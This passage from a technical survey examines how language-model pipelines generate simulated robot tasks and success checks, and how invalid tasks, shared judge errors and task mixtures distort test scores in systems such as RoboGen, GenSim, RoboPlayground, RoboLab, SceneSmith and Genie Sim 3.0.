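A rough calculation shows that a judge misses more faulty success checks when it shares the writer's misreadings. Suppose that 10% of generated checks are wrong and that a judge catches 77% of those, the FailBench figure. If its errors are independent of the writer's, 2.3% of all tasks keep a faulty check. If it shares half of the writer's misreadings, always lets those through and catches 77% of the rest, 6.2% do.

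GRS, which also generates simulated tasks, has a model write tests along with each task and revise the two together. When they disagree, the model can fix the task or weaken the test, and nothing ensures that it chooses correctly. Some systems prevent this by changing the order of work. In PyRUA-DataFarm, one agent role writes the success check, and the pipeline freezes it before another role starts writing the robot's program. The program must then succeed from starting positions that its writer has not seen, and an independent reviewer examines every finished video. On five real tasks for a two-armed robot, policies trained on 100 of its episodes per task succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations. Freezing the check prevents the program's writer from changing it to fit the program, but it also leaves any existing errors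 in the check uncorrected.

The simplest safeguard, which does not require a second model, is to run the success check on a robot that stands still and reject the task if the check passes. This would have caught the faulty microwave task, in which the check passed a robot that left the door open. It would not catch the misplaced spoon if the spoon started elsewhere on the table. Catching that error requires evidence that does not depend on the model's interpretation of the task, such as DemoFoundry's recordings or the judgment of a person who knows which side the spoon should be on.

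## What changes when a generated environment becomes a test?

Faulty tasks that pass these checks do much less harm in training than in a test. One of RoboGen's tasks was to load paper into a printer, but the 3D model had no movable tray, so no robot could have done it. In training, the learning algorithm fails at such a task and the developers lose some computing time. *RoboGen* reports that training takes an average of four to five hours per task on eight processor threads. At that rate, the 19 tasks its developers found faulty would take a 32-core machine about half a day.

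In a test, the same printer leads to the false conclusion that the policy cannot load paper. A developer who believes this might spend weeks collecting demonstrations of a skill the policy already has.

Faulty tasks can also do harm in training, such as when a wrong reward teaches a wrong movement. But developers can measure afterwards whether training tasks helped, while a test has no such later measurement to correct it. GenSim's training tasks improved policies on a real arm even though reviewers rejected a good share of a sample of them.

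The early pipelines were not designed for testing. *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for writing robot tests in plain language, notes that GenSim, RoboGen, Gen2Sim and AnyTask mainly serve to produce varied training data. Qin and colleagues add that the scene, the task and the evaluator can fail independently. If a robot is supposed to take a spoon out of a drawer, the drawer may be jammed, the instruction may name a fork, or the success check may test only whether the drawer is open.

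### How many recorded failures are real?

Suppose a policy tries each generated task once. Let v be the share of tasks that are valid and p the policy's success rate on those. Assume for now that every invalid task ends in a recorded failure. Valid tasks then contribute v(1 − p) to the failures and invalid tasks contribute 1 − v, so the share of recorded failures that are real is

v(1 − p) / (v(1 − p) + (1 − v))

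RoboGen's hand check lists 19 faulty tasks out of 155. The list has no repeats, so v = 136/155 = 0.877. The table applies this value to a test with 1,000 tasks.

| Policy's success on valid tasks | Real failures | False failures | Share of failures that are real | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 439 | 123 | 78% | 44% |
| 80% | 175 | 123 | 59% | 70% |
| 95% | 44 | 123 | 26% | 83% |
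| 99% | 9 | 123 | 7% | 87% |

The same set of tasks becomes less informative as the policy improves, because real failures become rarer while the false failures caused by invalid tasks remain. Once the policy's true success rate exceeds 86%, most recorded failures are false. Improving that rate from 95% to 99% eliminates four-fifths of the real failures but raises the recorded score only from 83% to 87%. For nine out of ten recorded failures to be real, at most about one task in 180 can be invalid at a true success rate of 95%, and one in 900 at 99%.

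These figures depend on how the test judges success. Six of RoboGen's 19 faults are in the reward functions or the steps, and a faulty reward affects a test only if it also serves as the success check. If people write a correct success check for every task, only the 13 faulty scenes still affect the test. Then v is 142/155, or 0.916, and 35% of failures are real at p = 95%.

Some invalid tasks also produce false passes. In two of the faulty scenes, the robot was supposed to open a window and a pair of glasses that were already open. In two others, GPT-4 misread a chair's joint and swapped the rewards for folding and unfolding it. A success check with the same misreading could pass a robot that never touches the chair. If all four tasks always pass, the share of recorded failures that are real rises to 31% at p = 95%, even though a policy that cannot open a window now gets credit for opening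 one. The list of failures would not show that error.

The value of v is also uncertain. It comes from a 2023 model, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, but people who check tasks by hand can miss faults.

### Why does searching for failures make this worse?

The discussion so far has assumed that tasks are sampled at random from the generator. Developers who want to find a policy's weaknesses may prefer failure search, which selects scenes where the policy is likely to fail. This search is especially likely to select invalid tasks, because the policy fails them every time.

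For the policy with 95% success on valid tasks, 26% of the failures in a random first round are real. Suppose the search then makes the same number of small variations on each failed task. Suppose also that all variations on invalid tasks are invalid, and that the policy fails half of the variations on valid tasks it failed. Then only 15% of the failures in the second round are real, and 8% in the third.

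Repeating each run does not filter out failures caused by impossible tasks. A policy that fails a valid task at random one time in 20 will almost never fail it three times in a row, but it will fail an impossible task every time. A search that keeps only repeatable failures can therefore end up with a larger share of false failures than one that keeps them all.

The problem gets worse if the search can change the scene freely. The easiest way to stop a robot from opening a microwave is to put something heavy in front of the door. An obstacle is fair as long as the robot has some way around it, so the search needs to rule out scenes where the task is impossible.

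### Training filters remove the hard cases

Pipelines already filter the tasks they generate, but their developers designed those filters to produce good training data. Stricter filtering could therefore remove tasks that are bad for training because they are hard, even though a test may need them.

GenSim keeps a task only if its scripted oracle can solve it. To improve success rates, Wang and colleagues also left out complicated tasks such as loading boxes onto a pallet and the Tower of Hanoi. They note that some sound tasks are too hard to train a policy on, and they use training on single tasks to judge which ones are worth having. This selection makes sense for a training set, but in a test, sound tasks that policies find too hard are among the most useful.

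RoboGen prompts GPT-4 to place objects without collisions, and a routine pushes apart any that still overlap. This repairs physically impossible scenes, but it also makes a book wedged tightly between two others unlikely to appear. Holodeck arranges furniture the way people usually do, so its scenes rarely test how a robot handles a chair left in a doorway.

A filter that removes hard tasks more often than easy ones can make a policy look better than it is. Suppose 90% of valid tasks are easy and the policy succeeds on 98% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it succeeds on half. Its true success rate is 93.2%. If a filter removes four-fifths of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, the measured rate rises to 97.0%.

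When a task in RoboPlayground fails validation, a repair agent may move objects or relax a geometric constraint until the task passes. Qin and colleagues warn that such repairs can change a task's difficulty or meaning, and they recommend checking that the objective is still the same.

### Should every test task come with a solution?

A reference solution is the most direct evidence that a task can be done. But a test that requires one for every task can include only tasks the solver can complete. A test built with GenSim's oracle, for example, could never include opening a microwave. If a task has no reference solution, it may be impossible, so failing it is only weak evidence about the policy.

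RoboGen reports a success rate of zero on a task called "Open Dispenser Lid". It does not list this task as faulty, but it does list two other dispenser tasks as faulty because the lid cannot come off the body. The lid in the unsolved task may also have been stuck, or the learning algorithm may have been too weak. A filter that requires a solution would discard the task, possibly losing a good test. Without the filter, the pipeline would keep the task and might count a defect in the 3D model as a failure by every future policy.

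Weaker checks leave it unclear whether a robot can complete the task. RoboPlayground places the objects directly in their final arrangement, lets the physics settle and requires the success check to accept the result. This shows that the goal is stable and that the check recognises it, but not that a robot can reach it, so a task that requires putting a ball inside a sealed jar would pass.

In the RoboPlayground experiments, all six policies scored 0% on the Blue Block Stacking task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the policies' difficulty with multi-step tasks. This is plausible because even the best policy succeeded no more than 22% of the time at stacking several blocks in tasks it had trained on. But the policies would also have scored 0% if the test task were impossible. The main text reports planner demonstrations, which could rule that out, only for the training tasks.

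Developers can widen a test's coverage by giving the solver advantages that the policy lacks, such as exact object positions from the simulator and hundreds of attempts. The solver must still use the same robot body as the policy, which rules out a suction cup like RoboGen's if the policy controls a gripper with fingers.

A solution from a solver that reads the simulator's data doesn't prove that the policy has enough information to do the task. In GenSim's color-ordered-insertion, the oracle knows which of the four holes is the target, but a policy new to the task has to guess. A person steering the simulated robot with only its camera images and the instruction would also have to guess. A human solution is therefore better evidence that a task is valid, but it takes more work to obtain.

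Test designers can keep tasks that no solver has completed and report them separately. Only failures on solved tasks then count against the policy, because an unsolved task may be impossible. If a policy later completes an unsolved task as instructed, its run serves as the reference solution.

### A success rate depends on the generator

Even if every task is valid, a policy's success rate depends on how often the generator produces each kind of task. One policy that Wang and colleagues trained on many GenSim tasks at once scored 93.0% at inserting coloured spheres and 40.2% at handling two ropes. It would average 88% on a test with nine sphere tasks for every rope task, and 67% on a test with equal numbers of both. GenSim's library contains far more colour-matching tasks than rope tasks, so a test drawn from it would give a result closer to 88%.

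Neither mixture is correct. Developers who know where the robot will work can weight the tasks by how often each kind occurs there. Otherwise, they can report results for each kind separately, which avoids choosing a mixture. People also repeat themselves when they write tasks. When RoboPlayground's users wrote up to 50 tasks each, most people's new tasks soon resembled their earlier ones. Adding more people increased the variety more than adding tasks from the same person.

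The score also depends on which tasks and starting positions the generator draws. Suppose policy A succeeds 80% of the time and policy B 85%, each on its own random set of 200 scenes. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is 3.8 percentage points, so a five-point lead is weak evidence that B is better. If both policies run on the same 200 scenes instead, and B alone succeeds in 7% of them and A alone in 2%, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, because scenes that both solve or both fail no longer add noise.

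A fair comparison needs frozen scenes. Because a language model can write different code from the same prompt each time, developers have to save the code itself, along with the assets, the simulator version and the random seeds, the numbers that determine the "random" starting positions. They also have to freeze the success check. Wang and colleagues point out that two versions of a task with the same description can give different results if they differ in tolerance, in starting positions or in when the check runs. RoboPlayground keeps a history of each task's versions, with a summary of the assets and the goal in each.

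Once a frozen set of scenes is public, developers can tune their policies to it, deliberately or not. They can limit this by generating a new set for each round of testing, freezing it before anyone sees a result, and running every policy on it.

### When one generator writes both the training and the test

Using the same pipeline for training and testing is convenient, but the two sets of tasks then have the same gaps. If the generator always leaves free space around objects, the policy is never trained in clutter, and the test results don't show this.

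Training and test environments from the same generator can share the same mistakes. RoboGen's reward for "Fold Chair" misreads the chair's joint, so a policy trained on it would learn to unfold the chair. If the same generator writes the test and repeats the error, the success check will pass this policy and fail one that folds the chair correctly. A separately written test without that error would fail the first policy and pass the second.

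Near-duplicate tasks can inflate test scores. GenSim produced color-linked-ball-bowl-ordering and colored-bowl-ball-sorting, which Wang and colleagues identify as the same task. A random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. If a fifth of the test tasks have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the policy succeeds on 95% of those and 40% of the rest, its reported success rate on "unseen" tasks is 51% instead of 40%.

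Generating the training and test environments with different language models helps, but the two sets are still not independent if they share a simulator and an asset library. For example, if a policy was trained on every microwave in the library, testing it on those microwaves does not show whether it can open an unfamiliar one.

Some pipelines also adjust the training tasks to the policy's progress. Qin and colleagues argue that such pipelines need separately specified test tasks, because a curriculum guided by the policy's own success can become easier without improving the skill it is meant to teach.

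### What does a score below 5% mean?

A result in GenSim's appendix shows how difficult it can be to identify the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues trained policies on the ten human-written tasks and tested them on tasks written by GPT-4, where the policies succeeded less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this surprising and report it in a single sentence, without listing the tasks or their individual scores.

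The simplest explanation for the low score is that ten tasks are too few to teach a policy much about new ones. But unclear instructions could also explain part of it. Wang and colleagues mention the score while discussing instructions that conflict or are ambiguous. The word "pyramid", for example, can refer to structures with different numbers of layers.

Other GenSim results narrow the possibilities but don't settle the question. The oracle had solved each generated task, so the coded goals were probably achievable. Policies trained on ten of these tasks also did well on most of them. However, a policy can learn what an unclear instruction means from demonstrations, and the policies trained on human-written tasks had no demonstrations of the generated tasks.

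The earlier formula gives a rough range for the share of failures that were real. If s = vp is the recorded success rate, that share is (v − s) / (1 − s). With s at 5% and v between 41% and 80%, the lowest and highest acceptance rates among GenSim's reviewers, the share is between 38% and 79%. This range is only a guide, because the reviewers could also reject a valid task for being uninteresting.

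The low score supports Wang and colleagues' argument that policies need training on more varied tasks. It is ambiguous as a test result, because either the policies or the generated tasks could explain it. Testing the same policies on new tasks written by people would help, since a similarly low score there would suggest that the policies are the cause.

### What is an imperfect test still good for?

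The best defence of generated tests is that they can rank policies correctly even when their scores are wrong. If two policies face the same tasks and both fail all the invalid ones, each policy's score is its true success rate multiplied by v, the share of tasks that are valid. With RoboGen's v, policies with true success rates of 95% and 99% would score 83.4% and 86.9%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.5, but the order stays the same, so automated checks do not have to be perfect for the ranking to be correct.

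The ranking depends on the invalid tasks affecting both policies equally. If the weaker policy passes 30% of the invalid tasks, perhaps because it trained on tasks with the same mistakes, it gains 3.7 points and moves narrowly ahead. A ranking is therefore most trustworthy when the gap is large and neither policy trained on tasks from the generator that produced the test.

A person can also treat a recorded failure as a possible problem to investigate. With RoboGen's error rate, reviewers would look at about four failures to find each real one when the policy succeeds on 95% of valid tasks, and about 15 when it succeeds on 99%. At the speed of GenSim's reviewers, about 12 seconds per video, 167 failures would take about half an hour to review. Finding out why a robot failed would often take longer, but a few hours of checking is still little work compared with writing 1,000 test tasks by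 hand.

Reviewers can correct the overall score without examining every failure. If they check 50 failures at random and find that 13 are real, they can estimate that 26% of all failures are real, give or take about 12 percentage points. They also need to check a sample of the successes to catch false ones, such as a window-opening task that passed because the window was already open.

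## How have generation pipelines been rebuilt to evaluate policies?

Four systems published in 2026 generate tasks to test policies, and they differ mainly in how they decide whether a run succeeded. In RoboPlayground and RoboLab, a language model writes the success check as code before any policy runs. SceneSmith and Genie Sim 3.0 instead have a model look at each run and judge whether it succeeded.

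### A family of tasks from one sentence

RoboPlayground is deliberately limited to a table with cubes that carry colours, letters or numbers. Wang and colleagues criticise GenSim, RoboGen and similar pipelines for giving users no controlled way to vary a generated task and for keeping no record of how one task was derived from another. Without these, a lower score on a new task is hard to interpret, because the new task may differ from the old one in many ways.

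RoboPlayground therefore defines each task by five separate parts:

T = (A, ρ₀, G, ℓ, V)

Here A is the set of assets, ρ₀ is the distribution from which the simulator draws starting positions, G is the success check, which maps a simulator state to 0 or 1, ℓ is the instruction, and V is a set of paraphrases of ℓ. For "stack the red block on the yellow block", A holds two cubes, ρ₀ covers starting positions in a 30 by 50 cm area, and G checks whether the red cube rests on the yellow one. V might contain "put the red cube on top of the yellow one".

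A user types a task description, and a language model turns it into a fixed form that lists the objects, the starting arrangement and the goal. A feasibility agent checks the form against what the simulation offers and proposes a smaller task if needed, for example when the user wants more letter cubes than the 26 available. The model then writes the code from a prompt that includes the simulator's documentation, common errors and two or three examples from a set of ten human-written tasks.

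A program first checks the goal without simulating physics. It builds a graph of which block supports which and rejects any goal with circular support, such as A holding up B, B holding up C and C holding up A. Every block must also have a chain of supports that ends at the table. A physics simulation then gives the blocks 50 steps to settle in the goal arrangement before the success check runs. No block may drift more than 1 cm during another 50 steps. If a test fails, one of six repair agents changes the code, for at most five rounds.

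Tasks with letters need additional rules. A letter counts as visible if at least three of five lines drawn from the camera to its face are unobstructed. It counts as readable if its face points within about 14° of the expected direction and the letter is within about 20° of upright. Wang and colleagues tuned these limits by trial and error, so a policy can fail a spelling task by missing a limit that the instruction doesn't state.

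The user varies a task by typing a request, which the system sorts into one of five categories. A "tweak" changes a colour or a count, an "extend" adds something, a "modify" changes properties within the existing structure, a "pivot" rewrites the goal, and a "fresh" request starts an unrelated task. Wang and colleagues treat "tweak" and "extend" variants as directly comparable with the original task because they preserve its structure and success check. This can be only loosely true of "extend", since adding a green block to a two-block tower adds a condition to the goal and makes the tower easier to knock over.

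RoboPlayground's version history includes a hash of each version's code, a short string that changes if the code does. Two laboratories can compare hashes to confirm that they are running the same task. Users can also return to an earlier version by asking for it in words.

### Do the success checks match the instructions?

Wang and colleagues compared RoboPlayground with GenSim and Cursor, a commercial code editor with an AI agent. The margins they report are consistent with a sample of ten test cases, so a difference of 20 percentage points would be two cases.

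| Measure | RoboPlayground | Cursor | GenSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs for ten simulation steps | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| People approve pictures of the start and the goal | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Language model's score for how well the success check fits the instruction (out of 100) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 38.8 |

The last row matters most for a test, and RoboPlayground's average score there is below 80, the minimum in the reviewing model's prompt for a success check to count as aligned with its instruction. People gave a perfect score, but they looked at pictures of the blocks and not at the code, so their score doesn't establish whether the checks are aligned. The reviewing model may also be too strict.

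Every validation stage that runs the success check runs it on an arrangement that is supposed to pass, so these stages would not catch a check that accepted everything. Running the check on a robot that stands still would expose the fault.

Validation still greatly affects whether tasks work. With every validation stage turned off, only 12% of tasks ran and passed their own success check. Checking the code for errors without running it was enough to raise this to 96%, and the later physics tests changed the rate by at most one task in 26.

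RoboPlayground is also easier to use than Cursor or GenSim. Wang and colleagues had 26 people, mostly students, build block pyramids with each tool. Participants failed to finish 14% of the tasks with RoboPlayground, 32% with Cursor and 56% with GenSim, whose command line accepts little more than a task name.

### What did swapping the colours reveal?

Wang and colleagues trained six vision-language-action models on the same motion-planner demonstrations of ten block tasks, and used RoboPlayground to make 12 variations of the tasks. The standard errors imply 50 runs per model and task. The next table compares five of the models on two of the trained tasks and close variations of them. Three of the five (GR00T, Dual and Adapter) use the same vision-language network but differ in how they turn its output into actions. "LoRA" fine-tuning trains only a small set of added weights.

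| Policy | Red left of yellow (trained) | Yellow left of red (new) | Red on yellow (trained) | Green on blue (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 68% | 78% | 66% | 62% |
| Dual | 84% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| π0.5 | 64% | 76% | 46% | 60% |
| Adapter | 26% | 4% | 56% | 0% |
| π0.5 with LoRA | 12% | 10% | 12% | 0% |

Adapter did somewhat better than π0.5 on the trained stacking task, but it never succeeded when the blocks were green and blue, while π0.5 succeeded in 60% of runs. A benchmark with only the original task would not have revealed this failure. Neither the scene nor the success check can explain it, because three other policies completed the same task under the same check more than half the time.

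The hardest variations changed what the robot had to do. No policy succeeded more than 2% of the time at taking a stack apart and rebuilding it, or at stacking two blocks on a marked patch. Wang and colleagues conclude that changes in behaviour are the main cause of failure, whatever the policy's design. The evidence for this is weaker than for the colour result, because the policies had trouble stacking several blocks even in tasks they had trained on. Their success rates therefore could not fall much further when a variation combined stacking with something new. Two policies each completed the patch task in one run out of 50, which suggests that it is possible.

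### RoboLab and its three kinds of competence

RoboPlayground trained and tested its policies in the same block world. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a system from NVIDIA, avoids this overlap by testing policies that learned from real-robot recordings. It copies the robot arm and camera positions of those recordings in a realistic simulator.

Its scene generator starts from a theme such as "messy counter". A language model chooses from about 300 assets and states relations between them, such as an apple on a plate. A solver turns the relations into coordinates, much as in Holodeck, and the simulator then runs for 300 steps. If an object moves more than about 2 cm, the language model receives a message with the object's name and the distance it moved, then revises the plan.

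Yang and colleagues compared 100 of these scenes with scenes from a simpler generator that puts objects on a grid and never revises. GPT-4.1 preferred RoboLab's scene in 82% of pairs. RoboLab's scenes also averaged 27 objects, compared with 14 for the simpler generator. But the simpler generator could not put one object on or inside another, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of revising.

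To generate a task, the language model receives the scene's objects with their dimensions, some example tasks, and sentence templates for three kinds of competence. Visual tasks depend on colour, size or object type. Procedural tasks involve stacking, turning an object or knowing how to handle it. Relational tasks involve counting, spatial relations, or words such as "and" and "or". The model assembles the success check from a library of ready-made conditions. The pipeline then checks the syntax, confirms that the objects exist, and rejects tasks such as putting a bowl into a smaller box. It does not have a robot or a planner attempt the task.

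RoboLab also rates each task's difficulty with the formula

D = N + w

where N is the number of subtasks and w is the weight of the most demanding skill: 0 for recognising an object, 1 for spatial reasoning, 2 for procedural reasoning and 3 for turning objects or handling moving ones. Picking up a named cup scores 1, which is "simple". Turning one cup upright scores 4, or "moderate", as does a sequence of four plain pick-ups. The formula therefore measures what the developers expect to be hard, and a robot may find otherwise.

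For a quality audit, Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write 812 tasks for 59 scenes, with two tasks in each of seven categories for 57 scenes and one per category for the two simplest. A program extracted the instruction and success conditions from each task's code, and o1 judged whether they matched. This kind of audit can detect an instruction that names the red cube when the code accepts any cube, but because it doesn't run the tasks, it can't detect that a cube is out of reach. o1 may also have repeated its own misreadings, since it was judging tasks it had written.

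### What RoboLab found about real-world policies

RoboLab tested five policies on a separate benchmark of 120 handmade tasks, so the scores provide little evidence about the generated tasks. They do show what the competence labels can add to a single success rate. Each policy attempted every task ten times. All five had further training on DROID, a large collection of real recordings from one type of robot arm.

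| Policy | All 120 tasks | Counting (7 tasks) | Spatial relations (29) | Colour (26) | Handling (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 65.7% | 21.0% | 23.8% | 10.0% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 44.3% | 15.9% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 18.6% | 7.2% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| π0 | 5.0% | 11.4% | 3.1% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| PaliGemma | 3.4% | 22.9% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The high counting scores in the second column may reflect objects that are easy to grasp rather than an ability to count, since only seven tasks involve counting. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect elsewhere in their results. π0.5 failed completely at tasks slightly shorter or longer than seven subtasks but succeeded about 20% of the time at seven, because one task with simple cubes dominated that group.

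Changing one thing at a time gives clearer evidence. When Yang and colleagues kept the scenes and goals but made the instructions vaguer, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. They argue that a policy that understands the task should perform about equally well however the instruction is phrased. That expectation is fair only if the vaguer instruction still identifies the goal. If a person could not tell which object to move, the lower score reflects the unclear instruction rather than the policy's failure to understand the task.

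RoboLab also records partial progress and mistakes. On complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 13.5% of runs, but its failed runs earned 35% of the available credit for intermediate steps. The event log also records errors that the final success check misses. In one successful run, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake, but the final state passed the check.

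A further experiment tested how sensitive the policies are to their surroundings, using two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl. Yang and colleagues varied a condition θ, such as the displacement of a camera, and trained a network to estimate which values of θ go with success. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) p(θ)

If all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, the left side is high exactly where the policy tends to succeed. For the robot's wrist camera, the left side peaked sharply near zero displacement. π0.5 succeeded in 85% of runs with the external camera moved, but only 60% with the wrist camera moved. For π0, the corresponding rates were 50% and 10%.

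Yang and colleagues also describe the policies as robust to lighting, with success rates of 90% to 100%. This is true of π0.5, but π0 succeeded in 70% of runs in dim light and in none with strong shadows or overexposure.

### SceneSmith builds a cluttered house

RoboLab tests robots at a table, whereas *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) generates whole rooms and houses, with enough small objects to make picking one up difficult. It first lays out the rooms, then adds furniture, wall and ceiling fixtures, and finally objects on shelves and tables.

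Three agents handle each stage. The designer adds and moves objects. The critic can inspect the scene but not change it, and scores it from 0 to 10 on qualities such as realism and fit with the prompt. The orchestrator decides whether to accept the scene or ask for another revision, and it can restore an earlier version if the scores drop.

Most objects are new. SceneSmith generates a picture of an object, reconstructs a 3D shape from it, and has a vision-language model estimate properties such as mass and friction. Objects with joints, such as cabinets, still come from an existing library. To remove overlaps, an optimiser then finds new positions p that minimise

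‖p − p₀‖²

where p₀ holds the original positions, subject to a tiny gap between every pair of objects. A short simulation lets everything settle, and the pipeline deletes whatever has fallen over or off its surface. This makes the scene stable, but it could also delete the cup that a task depends on.

SceneSmith's rooms have 71 objects on average, compared with 23 in Holodeck's, and 95.6% of the objects stay still in the simulator, compared with 31.9% in Holodeck's. In a study, 205 participants compared rooms from the two systems and found SceneSmith's more realistic in 88.6% of comparisons.

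The critic's contribution is less certain. People preferred the full system to a version without a critic in 51.8% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance in a study of this size. The version without a critic cost 70% less but placed 24% fewer objects. The extra objects may justify the higher cost when testing whether a robot can pick things out of clutter.

### Scenes that leave the task undone

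SceneSmith's test pipeline starts from a task such as "pick a fruit and place it on a plate". A language model works out which objects and rooms the task needs (here, a fruit and a plate), what must not be true at the start (the fruit is already on the plate), and what can vary. It then writes a set of different scene prompts, perhaps a rustic kitchen with a pear and a modern one with a banana, and SceneSmith builds a scene from each.

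The condition on the starting state guards against a fault in RoboGen's tasks, where the robot was supposed to open a window that was already open. The scene generator may not meet this condition, so the pipeline still has to check the finished scene.

After the robot has finished, an evaluator agent decides whether it completed the task, without a success check written in advance. The agent has tools that list the objects, measure the distance between two of them, report whether one supports the other, and render images. For the fruit task, it tests each pair of fruit and plate for support. It uses images when the measurements are inconclusive, for example when judging whether an object is inside a container.

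Pfaff and colleagues tried this on four pick-and-place tasks with 25 scenes each. They compared a planner-based policy with a deliberately worse version, which moved more abruptly and kept less distance from obstacles. The evaluator judged each scene at the start and after each policy's attempt, and it agreed with a person in 299 of 300 judgments. They disagreed about a fruit that landed on the edge of a plate, which the person counted as a success and the evaluator did not.

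If no scene began with its task complete, people counted about 29 successes among the 300 states, so an evaluator that always answered "failed" would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. Overall agreement is therefore less informative than the agent's separate results on successes and failures. It recognised about 28 of the 29 successes and approved none of the roughly 271 failures. That is far better than the 0.77 balanced accuracy of the best judge on FailBench, probably because SceneSmith's agent can read exact positions and the tasks have simple goals. With only 29 successes, however, the agent's true rate of recognising successes could be as low as about 82%.

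The comparison of policies is much weaker, and its data cannot support Pfaff and colleagues' claim that the system can detect meaningful differences. The standard policy succeeded in 16 of 100 scenes and the degraded one in 12. In the most favourable case, the degraded policy succeeded only in scenes where the standard one did too, so the results differed in just four scenes. If the two policies were equally good, the standard one would win all four by chance one time in 16. If the policies ran on separate scenes, a test would need roughly 1,200 scenes per policy to detect a difference of this size reliably.

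The evaluator also does not identify why the standard policy failed 84 times. It checks only whether the fruit is on the plate, so a failure could mean that the robot dropped the fruit or that no collision-free path to the plate existed. Human judges would record a failure in an impossible scene too, so their agreement with the evaluator does not rule out failures caused by the scene rather than the policy.

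### Genie Sim 3.0 and a judge that watches the run

*Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a system from the robot maker AgiBot, uses models to write the tasks and to judge the test runs. A user describes a scene in a chat, and a language model converts the request into a list of objects and relations. A search over 5,140 assets finds the closest matches, and the model writes a program that places them. The program contains random functions, so it can produce many layouts, each with a graph that records which objects are on, in or next to others.

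A language model takes a scene and a set of rules about actions and generates instructions, each with its own evaluation file. The simulator saves images during the run. A vision-language model then receives the images in order, along with the formal description of the task, and returns a verdict with reasons. The reasons make the verdict easier for a person to check, though a model can also give plausible reasons for a wrong verdict.

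Yin and colleagues plan to release more than 100,000 evaluation scenarios, but their published comparison of policies uses far fewer distinct tasks. The scores in the table range from 0 to 1.

| Group of tasks | π0.5 | ACoT-VLA | GR00T-N1.7 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (10 tasks) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Manipulation (10) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Spatial reasoning (8) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

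The ranking of the first two policies changes from group to group, so a combined score would depend on the mix of tasks. All four policies also had extra training on Genie Sim's synthetic data, so their training likely included any patterns the generator tends to produce, such as the way it spaces objects.

A separate group of tests changed the conditions of a pick-and-place task. Rewording the instruction lowered scores by at most 0.06, while changing the robot's starting pose or the camera position lowered them by up to 0.26. In RoboLab, by contrast, vaguer instructions reduced π0.5's successes by nearly half. Rewording may have had a smaller effect because it need not remove information, and because Genie Sim's policies were trained on varied phrasing.

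Yin and colleagues report several experiments on how well simulated scores match real ones, but none compares the judging vision-language model's verdicts with a person's. They also do not separate the scores that depend on the model from those that depend on coded rules. This makes it hard to interpret results on a task such as "Clean the Desktop", where three policies scored 0.00 and the fourth 0.02. The policies may be unable to do the task, or the model may be applying a stricter standard than the instruction implies.

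### Should code or a model decide?

With a model as judge, nobody has to write a success check for every task, and the model can handle goals that are hard to code, such as "Place a fruit on a plate", which applies to any fruit and any plate in a newly generated house. A coded check could also handle this goal, but only if the scene labels every object reliably. Pfaff and colleagues accept that the flexibility comes "at the cost of determinism", meaning that the same final state may get a different verdict if it is judged again.

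Random errors make policies harder to tell apart. If a judge recognises a share r of successes and a share q of failures, it shrinks the difference between two policies by the factor

r + q − 1

If both recognition rates are 0.77, as in FailBench, a true difference of four points appears as 2.2. Near SceneSmith's success rates, detecting that difference would take about six times as many runs as with a perfect judge. With the recognition rates measured for SceneSmith's evaluator, the difference would shrink only to about 3.9 points, so for simple tasks the evaluator's loss of determinism reduces accuracy only slightly.

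Errors that depend on the policy are more harmful than random ones, because averaging over more runs does not remove them. For example, a judge that relies on images may reject a run because the robot's arm hides the object at the end. A policy that always leaves its arm there would lose points for something unrelated to the task. An evaluator that can read object positions is less prone to this error.

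Coded checks also make mistakes, but they make the same ones every time. If the code for "left of" has the direction reversed, it will misjudge all policies until somebody corrects it. Rerunning the corrected code on saved states then fixes every past score. A coded limit also applies the same rule to every robot in ambiguous cases, such as a fruit on the edge of a plate.

Code is also easier to review. RoboPlayground's experiment on new tasks had 3,600 runs, but a person could inspect its 12 success checks in an afternoon. With SceneSmith, Pfaff and colleagues had to look at all 300 states to know how far to trust the verdicts, and a new kind of task would need a new sample. Code is therefore the better choice for tests that many laboratories will repeat, wherever the goal can be stated precisely. A model is then more useful as a second check, to find runs where the code's result doesn't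 match the images.

Repeating the verdict on a saved run is still easier than repeating the run itself. Yang and colleagues note that both simulators and policies behave partly at random, so they recommend several attempts per task. The last column of the table therefore refers to judging a saved run again.

| System | Who writes the success check | Who verifies it | Same verdict on a saved run? |
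|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPlayground | Language model, as code | Automatic tests on the goal arrangement; a language model and people in the experiments | Yes |
| RoboLab (generated tasks) | Language model, from a library of coded conditions | Automatic tests of syntax and objects; o1 in the audit | Yes |
| SceneSmith | Nobody in advance; an agent decides after each run | People, for all 300 judgments in the experiment | Not guaranteed |
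| Genie Sim 3.0 | Language model writes the evaluation file; a vision-language model gives the verdict | Nobody in the published experiments | Not guaranteed |

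## How can a pipeline look for failures instead of sampling at random?

None of these four systems automatically uses a policy's results to choose the next scene. This gets expensive as policies improve. If a policy fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a robot fails in 1% of runs, it takes 299 randomly sampled runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. One failure is seldom enough to find a cause, and collecting ten at a 1% rate would take about 1,000 runs on average, nearly all of them successful.

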